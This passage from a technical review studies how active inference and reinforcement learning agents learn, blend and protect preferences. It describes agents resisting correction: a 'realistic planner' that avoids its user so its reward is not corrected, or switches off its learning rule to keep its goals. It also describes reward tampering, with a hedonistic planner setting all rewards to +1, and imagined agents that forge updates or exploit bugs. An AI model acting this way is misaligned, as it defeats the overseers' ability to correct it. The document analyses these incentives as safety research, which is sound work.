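F is the same before and after a swap, so a designer can't use it to detect one. The easiest test is to put the agent in a room known to be warm and see which state it believes it is in. Statisticians have the same problem when they interpret hidden states, and *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) uses two remedies. One is to sort the states by a meaningful quantity. For this agent, state 1 would always be the state with the higher chance of a "warm" reading. The other is to keep a reference copy of the parameters and relabel the states in each new version to match it as closely as possible.

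A few labelled examples may also be enough. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves, under several assumptions, that knowing the correct labels in a small set of situations determines the labels everywhere. The result is for hidden actions, but the same idea could work for hidden states. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining the goal by a description that the agent matches to objects in its learned model. For example, the description "whichever state usually gives warm readings" would still pick out the right state after a swap.

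Preferences over sensor readings avoid the problem, because the sensor determines what "warm" means. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, since designers care about the world and an agent's inputs are only a proxy for it. The cold-room agent could satisfy a preference for "warm" readings by holding a match under the sensor.

### What the observation model allows

Preferences over readings also depend, through A, on what the agent has learned. As with the sensor that is right only six times in ten, some preferences over readings correspond to no preference over states. The cheap sensor reads "warm" with probability 0.9 in a warm room and 0.2 in a cold one, so the forecast for a "warm" reading lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and cannot match a preference of 0.95. Even if the agent is certain that the room will be warm, a risk of 0.02 nats remains.

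Champion and colleagues give the general rule that if an agent has preferences C_s over states and C_o over observations, and both use the agent's own A, then C_o = A C_s. The valid preferences over observations are therefore the weighted averages of the columns of A. For two readings, they form a line segment, which is shorter when the sensor is less reliable. The designer can choose C_o freely only if A is a permutation matrix, in which each state produces its own observation without error.

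When the agent learns A, this range moves while C_o stays put. Let x be the preference for "warm" readings, and let a_w and a_c be the chance of a "warm" reading in a warm and in a cold room. If the agent chooses between a room it knows is warm and one it knows is cold, the two policies differ in G by

G_cold − G_warm = (a_w − a_c) ln(x / (1 − x))

The effect on an agent with a fixed x of 0.8 and a γ of 1 is:

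| "Warm" readings in a warm room | "Warm" readings in a cold room | Chance of choosing the warm room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

An agent that learns its sensor is poor puts less effort into being warm. This makes sense if its preferences are only over readings, but its designer presumably wanted it to be warm. The agent in the last row now seeks out cold rooms because it has learned A the wrong way round, perhaps by assigning readings to the wrong states early on.

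The same thing can happen with several preferences at once. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), a simulated forager has three bodily needs and uses Dirichlet counts to learn how well its internal signals reflect each one. The study distinguishes two ways a need can gain priority, through more precise signals or through changes in preferences. By the formula above, a need with more precise signals would have more influence on the agent's choices even if the preferences for all three were equally strong.

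Translating a preference over readings into one over states, and freezing that instead, can change the agent's choice. Suppose x is 0.7 and the agent learns that a_w is 0.9 and a_c is 0.6. The equation C_o = A C_s then gives a preference of one third for warm states. An agent with the original preference over readings still chooses the warm room, with a G of 0.44 against 0.70 for the cold one. An agent with the translated preference chooses the cold room, with a G of 1.08 against 1.42 for the warm one. The first agent cares only moderately about "warm" readings, but it also avoids the cold room because the readings there are so ambiguous. The translation depends only on which mixture of rooms would produce "warm" readings 70 percent of the time. Champion and colleagues warn about translations of this kind.

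A designer can detect an incompatible preference by solving C_o = A C_s after each update to A and checking that every number in C_s lies between zero and one. Tracking a_w − a_c is also worthwhile, because a preference can remain compatible while its influence on behaviour fades. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer, since they are always valid. They add that it may not be possible to specify such preferences when a neural network learns the states, because its internal representation can be tangled and hard to interpret. Preferences over states also bring back the problem of swapped labels. An agent that learns its own A therefore needs some fixed reference from outside the model, such as a few rooms whose temperature the designer knows.

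### Preferences that depend on context

A designer may want an agent's preferences to vary with its situation. Poschl (2025), in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, proposes a way to do this without learning new preferences each time. The agent stores a few value profiles. Each has its own outcome preferences C, policy precision γ and policy priors E, which are biases towards certain actions regardless of their expected free energy. A matrix Z links the profiles to hidden contexts. If q(s) is the agent's belief in context s, the weight of profile k and the resulting preferences are

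w_k = Σ q(s) Z_sk

C = Σ w_k C_k

The C_k are logits, and the agent blends E and γ with the same weights. Each new observation can change the agent's beliefs about the context and therefore its preferences, even though the profiles never change.

For example, suppose the cold-room agent prefers warmth with probability 0.8 by day and 0.2 by night. If it is 90 percent sure that it is day, its preference for warmth is 0.75. If it is only 58 percent sure, the preference is 0.56, which is close to indifference between warm and cold.

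Poschl tested profiles in a simulated game with two slot machines. In the volatile context, the better machine pays out 70 percent of the time and the worse one 30 percent, and they swap roles every ten trials. In the stable context, the chances are 90 and 10 percent and don't change. The agent can play either machine, do nothing, or ask for a hint, which is right 85 percent of the time. It has to infer the context from its winnings. The volatile profile had a precision of 2 and a strong bias towards asking for hints (a logit of 3.0), while the stable profile had a precision of 4 and a weak bias (0.5).

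The simulation produced five runs of 400 trials, with the context changing every 40. Poschl then fitted three models to the choices: one with profiles, one with a fixed precision and one whose precision fell as the agent became less sure which machine was better. He compared them by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. On data from the agent with profiles, the profile model scored 73 and the others 162 and 181. On data from the agent with fixed precision, the profile model scored 53 and the fixed-precision model 9, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the profile model's better fit to the first data set. In one fitted model, the agent asked for hints in about 64 percent of volatile trials and 25 percent of stable ones.

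Poschl concludes that the agent adapts through its bias towards hints and not through its precision. The fit doesn't support this very well. The fitted precision was 5 for both profiles, although the true values were 2 and 4, and 5 was the highest value the search allowed. The fitted biases were 6 and 1, double the original 3.0 and 0.5, but the search could only scale both biases by a common factor, so no data could have changed their ratio. The two profiles differed only in precision and bias towards hints, so the experiment shows that a shift in beliefs can change an agent's habits. It doesn't test blended outcome preferences, the part of the proposal that would change the agent's goals.

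Using profiles that way can leave an agent acting on a mixture that nobody designed. Poschl ran the fitted agent for 200 trials in a context that stayed volatile, and the weight on the volatile profile remained at about 0.58, so the agent acted on a mixture of the two profiles throughout. He attributes this to noisy rewards, which kept the agent from becoming certain.

A mixture can even give the highest probability to an outcome that neither profile ranks first. Suppose the sensor has three readings, warm, lukewarm and cold. The day profile prefers them with probabilities (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and the night profile with (0.01, 0.19, 0.80). If the agent thinks that day and night are equally likely, averaging the logits gives (0.24, 0.52, 0.24), so the agent prefers lukewarm readings. This happens because each profile gives the other's favourite a very low probability, while both give lukewarm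 a moderate one. The compromise looks reasonable here, but it would be less reasonable if one profile favoured turning left at a junction, the other favoured turning right, and the compromise was to drive straight ahead into a wall.

Swapped labels can also cause problems with profiles. Poschl notes that renumbering the profiles doesn't change how well the model fits. He fixes A and B in advance, so his agents never have to learn what the contexts are. If an agent did learn the contexts and their labels swapped while Z stayed the same, it would use its night profile by day. Poschl designed the profiles and Z by hand and hasn't yet compared the model with the behaviour of people or animals.

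To detect unwanted blending, a designer can record the weights alongside the agent's choices and check that the weights approach 0 or 1 when the context stays the same for a long time. The agent could avoid blends by using only the most probable profile, but its preferences would then jump whenever its belief crossed 50 percent. The designer can also build the most important preferences into every profile. Blending preserves any odds that all the profiles share, because the agent averages logits. If each profile prefers a safe temperature to a dangerous one by at least 100 to 1, so does every mixture of them, however uncertain the agent is about the context.

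## Would an agent steer or protect the preferences it learns?

An agent whose preferences depend on its experience has some control over what it will come to want, because it largely chooses its experience. It would learn to like the cold if it stayed in the cold room, but would mostly go on liking warmth if it moved next door. Even an agent without foresight can get stuck with preferences it formed by chance early on. An agent that foresees a change in its preferences might try to prevent it or bring it about.

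### Three planners

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, distinguish three planners by how they treat future changes to their own goals:

- The ignorant planner doesn't foresee any change. It scores the whole future by its present preferences and assumes that it will carry out its plan.
- The realistic planner foresees the change and knows that its later self will act on the new preferences, but it still scores the future by its present ones. It has a reason to prevent the change.
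- The hedonistic planner foresees the change too, but scores each moment by the preferences it will have at that moment. It has a reason to become easy to satisfy.

Suppose spending time in the cold room would change the agent's preferences from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.9). Staying there after the change has a risk of 1.15 nats per step under its present preferences and 0 under its later ones. The ignorant and realistic planners use 1.15, while the hedonistic planner uses 0.

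The ignorant and realistic planners differ in what they expect to do later. With a precision γ of 1, an agent that still prefers warmth leaves the cold room three times in four, but one that has adapted leaves only about one time in four. The realistic planner takes this into account and, measured by its present preferences, expects an average risk of 0.85 nats per later choice if it adapts and 0.30 if it doesn't. It would therefore accept up to 0.55 nats of extra risk per choice to keep its preferences, for instance by switching off its learning rule. The ignorant planner would accept no extra risk, because it expects to follow its plan whether or not it adapts.

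Once the hedonistic planner has adapted to a room, even a cold one, only the sensor's ambiguity of 0.325 nats remains, and the dark closet has no ambiguity. By the agent's present preferences, the closet is the worst choice, at 1.61 nats per step against 0.35 for moving next door. But if the agent starts with preference counts of 8 and 2 and adds each reading to them, the closet has the lower total over about 65 readings or more, because the risk fades as the agent adapts while the ambiguity next door remains. If one reading were enough to change its preferences completely, the agent would only need to look five readings ahead. A hedonistic planner that looks far enough ahead would therefore enter the closet in order to become an agent that prefers it.

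*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that influence people, where the length of the planning horizon matters in the same way. In one of its examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at 100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust comes later.

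*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the three kinds of planning to a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward for rocks. When the agent walks past the user, its reward is corrected. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

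| Planner | Foresees changes to its preferences | Risk of staying in the cold once adapted | Best plan with rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | No | 1.15 | Doesn't avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds |
| Realistic | Yes | 1.15 | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Hedonistic | Yes | 0 | Sets both rewards to +1 and gathers everything |

The 2016 paper had concluded that the ability to modify oneself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. That describes the realistic planner, which in the grid world evades the user. The two results are compatible, because "harmless" in the earlier one means that the agent won't abandon the goals it starts with. This is good news only if those goals are right. (*Model-based Utility Functions* had already argued that an agent would not choose to change its utility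 function. According to Everitt and colleagues, that proof shows only that some optimal policy leaves the goals alone, whereas theirs covers essentially all optimal policies.)

Standard active inference is ignorant planning. The usual formula for expected free energy, restated in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025), scores every possible outcome of a policy against a single fixed preference distribution. It also scores each policy as a whole, as if the agent couldn't choose differently later. The formula rewards learning about A and B but doesn't forecast how C will change. Sajid and colleagues' frozen-lake agent went slightly further, since uncertainty about its preferences was one of its reasons to explore, but it didn't compare the preferences it might end up with.

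A programmer could build a hedonistic planner by accident. The natural way to give an agent more foresight is to simulate it forward, including its learning rule, and add up the risk at every simulated step. If the simulation updates C as it runs, it scores each step with the updated C. Scoring every step with a saved copy of the present C avoids this, but produces a realistic planner if the simulated agent still acts on the updated C. To build an ignorant planner, the programmer also has to use the saved copy to choose the simulated actions.

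An ignorant planner does nothing to protect its preferences from accidents. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between ignorant and realistic planning depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. They also show that two conditions must hold for an ignorant planner to have no reason to interfere with its preferences. First, its preferences must affect the world only through its actions. If a caretaker read the agent's preference counts and heated the building to suit them, the agent could gain by altering the counts. Second, the agent must score outcomes and not the preference parameters themselves. For a realistic planner to want only to preserve its preferences, changes to them must also carry no information about the world. If a designer lowered the preference for warmth whenever a heatwave was coming, the agent might try to provoke an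 adjustment to learn the forecast.

For other kinds of AI systems, this literature relies mostly on arguments and imagined scenarios. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues imagine the opposite, a chess program that changes its goal. It exploits a bug in its text interface to make everything count as a win, and then only has to stop anyone from changing the goal back. They later added an imagined agent that forges its manufacturer's updates. They also wrote that reinforcement learning agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that judgement is now more than five years old. The real cases that Carroll and colleagues mention, flattery by chatbots and clickbait from recommenders, concern influence on people and aren't evidence that an AI system's own values have drifted.

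### Riggable and influenceable learning

If what an agent learns to want doesn't depend on what it does, even a hedonistic planner has nothing to steer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when this is so. Their agent learns a reward function R while acting, and tries to do well by the R that it will end up with. Let h be the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The learning process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent should expect to end up with is the same whatever it does:

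Σ P(h | π) E[R | h] is the same for every policy π

Otherwise it is riggable. A stronger property is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent learns its goal only by finding out facts about its environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The second sum runs over the possible environments. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

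The example in the paper is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who settles the matter by asking one parent. Banking pays more easily. What the child expects the parents to say determines which property holds:

| The child's expectation | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
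| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child's career is already settled, and asking either one reveals it. If their answers are independent, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but the choice will decide the career when their answers happen to differ. If the child knows that they disagree, it can pick its career by choosing which parent to ask.

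Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a version of this in a grid of 12 squares. Reaching the money was worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to ask the mother before taking the money, because her answer counted only once the agent heard it. It scored 9.5, while an agent that acted directly on what she would have said scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went to the money. Its expected score was 4.9 by its own goal, which was half banker and half doctor, but by the correct goal it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. This scored 2.45 by the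 correct goal, compared with 5.0 for asking the mother.

Influenceable learning can fail badly even when it is unriggable. Suppose one coin toss decides both which side a chess agent plays and which side it should want to win, so that the two always match. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule for what it should want. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now wants its own side to lose, which is much easier than winning.

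Fitting preferences to experience is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can influence which preferences it learns. If the cold-room agent starts with preference counts of 8 for warm and 2 for cold and takes ten readings, it will on average end with a preference for warmth of 0.45 if it stays and 0.75 if it moves each time. A standard active inference agent doesn't exploit this because it doesn't foresee how its actions will change its preferences, so its safety depends on that limitation in its planning rather than on the learning rule.

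### Preferences that the agent can't steer

A designer can make preference learning uninfluenceable in active inference by treating the right preference as one more hidden state, w. The matrix A then describes what people are likely to say or do for each value of w, and no action in B changes w. The agent updates its belief Q(w) by Bayes' rule, so it can't expect any policy to shift that belief in a particular direction. In reinforcement learning, Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. They show that, under similar conditions, the agent's only reason to influence what people tell it is to make their answers more informative.

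A learning process whose beliefs are uninfluenceable can still be riggable in its preferences, depending on how the agent turns Q(w) into preferences. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it should prefer warmth by 0.8 to 0.2 or cold by the same margin. Averaging either the probabilities or the logits gives a blend of (0.5, 0.5), under which every reading has a loss of 0.69 nats. If the agent first finds out which preference is right but is locked in the cold room and can't act on the answer, the average loss is 0.92. A planner that foresees this would refuse to ask, like the agent that avoided both parents. To remove the incentive, the agent has to average the losses under the two preferences without turning the result back into a probability distribution. Its expected loss would then be 0.92 whether or not it asked.

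Another drawback is that the designer has to specify how people's words and actions depend on w. Within the model, the agent can't learn this from data because it never observes w itself. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise. The agent can also seek better information in unwelcome ways, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

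Armstrong and colleagues describe a construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent that maximises whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it instead maximises the reward function that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on. An active inference agent built this way would learn its preferences from the readings that a fixed default policy would have produced, whatever it actually does. It would need A and B to be accurate enough to predict readings that never happened, and predicting them may take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy.

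The default policy must also be good. If the default is to stay in the cold room, the agent will learn to prefer cold readings nine times in ten. That preference is wrong, even though the agent's actions can't corrupt it.

All these methods limit the designer as well as the agent. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. To rule out steering completely, a designer must decide in advance what counts as evidence about the right preferences. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

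### Uncertainty about preferences as a safeguard

An agent that knows it may have the wrong preferences has a reason to accept correction. In the earlier example, the agent is undecided between preferring warmth to cold by 0.8 to 0.2 and preferring cold to warmth by the same margin. If it must choose without help between a room known to be warm and one known to be cold, either choice has an expected loss of 0.92 nats per reading. Asking a person whose answer is right nine times in ten lowers the expected loss to 0.47, a reduction of 0.44 nats for every reading that follows. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent planning for several possible goals may be more careful about side effects.

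This protection disappears as the agent becomes more confident. If it is already 95 percent sure that it should prefer warmth, hearing "cold" from the same person lowers that to 68 percent. It would still choose the warm room, so it has no reason to ask. An agent that became 95 percent sure for bad reasons would behave the same way. The protection therefore depends on the agent staying uncertain for as long as there is a real chance that it is wrong.

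Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, propose a safety measure based on free energy that they say accounts for uncertainty about preferences. In their design, a "gatekeeper" program holds the stakeholders' preference distribution and hides it from the agent. The gatekeeper simulates the outcomes of the agent's policy and intervenes when the expected free energy is too high. Walters and colleagues suggest that hiding the preferences helps guard against reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what anyone intended.

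The researchers tested gatekeepers in a simulation of 24 vehicles on a highway. Twelve of the vehicles drove aggressively by default, and gatekeepers controlled none, four or all of these. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures of ten steps, averaged its estimate of risk with those of its neighbours, and switched its vehicle to a defensive style if the average was too high. The researchers ran each set-up 1,200 times. With four gatekeepers, crashes were slightly but measurably rarer than with none. With twelve, crashes were about as rare as under constant defensive driving for the first half of a run and more common after that. Twelve gatekeepers also did better than either driving style alone on a combined score for speed, collisions and safe distances.

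The experiment doesn't test uncertainty about preferences. Walters and colleagues assume that the gatekeepers' preferences are accurate and that everything on the road is visible, so they drop the free energy terms that would represent uncertainty. They note that what remains is the same as ordinary expected utility with a discount for later steps. The vehicles also don't learn, so none of them could have tried to manipulate its gatekeeper. The study supports the more modest conclusion that a separate program with fixed preferences can reduce crashes by choosing between two driving styles.

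### Preferences over beliefs

Hyland and Albarracin extend the preferences in active inference to the agent's own beliefs. Their aim is to explain why people resist changing their minds, which they attribute to the mental effort and social cost of doing so. After an observation, their agent chooses the belief q that maximises

U(q) + α E_q[ ln P(o|s) ] − λ D_KL[ q ‖ p ]

U(q) is how much the agent likes holding the belief, α is how much it cares about explaining the observation, and λ here is the cost of moving away from the old belief p. If U is constant and both α and λ are 1, the agent simply minimises the variational free energy F and follows Bayes' rule. If it likes belief in state i by an amount u_i, the best belief is

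q_i ∝ p_i exp[ (u_i + α ln P(o|i)) / λ ]

In the cold-room example, a "cold" reading next door lowered the agent's belief in warmth from 0.75 to 0.25. If the agent gains one nat from being certain that the room is warm, the same reading lowers the belief only to 0.48. With λ at 10, the belief falls only to 0.73.

The paper reports three small simulations. In the first, a higher λ kept beliefs closer to where they started, while a higher α made them more sensitive to evidence. The second compared a surprising piece of evidence supporting the agent's favourite belief with an unsurprising piece opposing it. The agent favoured the supporting evidence when λ was low and the opposing evidence when λ was high. In the third, two agents started with the same belief and saw the same evidence, but each liked a different conclusion. Their final beliefs were far apart when λ or α was low and closer together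 as either increased.

Preferences over beliefs could affect learned preferences in two ways. The first is through the counts for A, since the agent in the example would credit 0.48 of the "cold" reading to a warm room instead of 0.25. The second is more direct, because if an agent can care about its beliefs, a designer could also make it care about its preference counts, for instance by making it dislike losing its preference for warmth. The agent would then no longer score only outcomes, and even an ignorant planner would have a reason to protect its preferences or tamper with them. Both effects follow from the mathematics, but the simulations don't test them. Each covers a single update with no planning over time, an extension Hyland and Albarracin leave to future work.

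### When is a change of preferences legitimate?

The realistic planner treats every change to its preferences as a loss, and the hedonistic planner welcomes any change that makes life easier. People usually accept some changes and object to others. Learning to enjoy difficult music seems fine, but learning to put up with a bad job because there is no other seems less acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that can change a person's preferences. These include satisfying the person's initial preferences, their preferences at each moment and their final preferences. Each objective either permits influence that looks undesirable or is too cautious to be practical. An agent that scores by the person's initial preferences, as the realistic planner does, may still change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest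 ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

Their most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. If we treat staying as doing nothing, the cold-room agent rates moving above staying only when its preference for warmth is above about 0.38. An agent whose preference could fall to 0.1 would therefore have to stay, and by staying it would learn to like the cold. The rule is less restrictive when something else limits how far preferences can drift. For example, a reference penalty with λ at 1 would keep the preference at 0.45 or above, so the agent could move.

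Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes such a test, so in practice the test would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and note that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want. They think designers should limit how preferences change. Their limits apply to conflict between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals, identity and values, and to regret, measured by the preferences the person has at the end. They also want changes to rest on sound information and be free of manipulation. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch about people, and the paper reports no experiment.

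The limit on regret would do little to constrain the cold-room agent. Once the agent has adapted, it has no regrets, because the risk of staying is zero by its final preferences. Carroll and colleagues find the same weakness in scoring by final preferences. Any protection would therefore have to come mostly from the conditions about information and manipulation.

These conditions concern the history of a preference, which the preference parameters don't record. Suppose three agents' preferences for warmth have each fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. The first agent's designer moved delicate equipment into the building and told the agent to keep the rooms cool. The second was kept in the cold for a week by a jammed door. The third chose the closet because it foresaw that it would come to like it there. All three agents have the same C and will make the same choices from now on. To tell them apart, a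 designer would need a log of each change to the preferences and what caused it.
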